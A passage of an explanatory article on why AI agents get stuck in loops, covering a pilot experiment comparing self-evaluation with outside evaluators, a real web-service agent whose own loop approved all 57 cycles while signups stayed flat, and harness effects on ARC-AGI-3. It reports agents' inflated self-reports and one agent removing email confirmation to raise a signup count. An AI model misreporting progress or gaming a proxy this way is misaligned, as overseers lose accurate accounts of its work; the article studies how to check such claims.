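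To test whether the model was simply a poor judge, Park and Choi gave it a task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The model accepted no unhelpful changes on this task. When changes were accepted based on the agent's own report, half of them were still unhelpful. So a separate judge can be enough when the evidence is in the files, but it can't reliably predict how visitors will react.

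The agent also did nearly as well without seeing the signup numbers. When it learned only whether the evaluator had kept its change, the site ended with 110 signups on average, compared with 113 with full feedback. The benefit seems to come mainly from discarding bad changes, though the comparison is rough because each setup had only three runs.

### How far to trust an outside measure

Park and Choi call their experiment a pilot. It used one agent model, one open-ended task and a simulator they designed, and a different simulator could have rewarded the testimonials. They also changed their definition of false progress after registering their plan. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly no effect, which would have given a rate of zero for all three evaluators. The new definition also counts accepted changes that did harm. It is more sensible, but the late change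 is still a reason to wait for a larger study.

A real web service, whose agent ran for 61 cycles over about six weeks, motivated the study. The agent's own loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. When the operators switched to an outside evaluator, the agent moved from writing analyses to releasing changes. This matches the experiment, but it is a single case without a comparison group.

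An outside measure can also be a bad proxy. The agent once removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address. Simulated signups rose by 7, so the change would be an improvement judged by signup count. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified signups, a good reason that the simulator did not account for.

Real measures are noisy too. Suppose a site averages about 100 signups a week, and a change raises that average to 105. More than a third of the time, random variation would still make the week after the change look no better than the week before. An evaluator that accepts only changes followed by an immediate rise would reject many small improvements, as well as repairs that aren't supposed to affect signups.

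When an agent's goal is something outside the text, the experiment gives fairly good support for checking the agent's claims against evidence the agent can't write. It provides little evidence of how large the benefit is, or for basing decisions on a single number.

### Finding the part that failed

A loop looks the same from outside whether the cause is a learned value estimate, a misleading note or a broken tool, but the repairs are different. The CoinRun agent's preference for running right was in its weights, so changing it required more training or an edit to the network. In Park and Choi's experiment, the weights were the same under all three evaluators, and changing the evaluator alone raised the final result from 76.7 to 113 signups, so that failure came from the setup around the model.

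ARC-AGI-3 gives a similar comparison for memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's record of the game. Most of the shortfall on the standard harness was therefore apparently due to a problem with memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have blamed the model's reasoning.

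Developers can test for such causes one at a time. They can restart a stuck agent from the same position with the false theory removed from its notes, or replace a tool's output with a correct description of the situation. If the agent then moves on, the notes or the tool caused the loop. If it rebuilds the same theory from clean notes, the cause is more likely the weights or the instructions.

Even then, reinforcement learning may not be the cause. GPT-5.5's confusion with Breakout probably came from its knowledge of famous games, which it could have learned from ordinary text. To find out whether reinforcement learning makes a language model stick with a failing plan, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training, with the same harness and instructions. Neither the ARC Prize analysis nor Park and Choi's experiment made that comparison.
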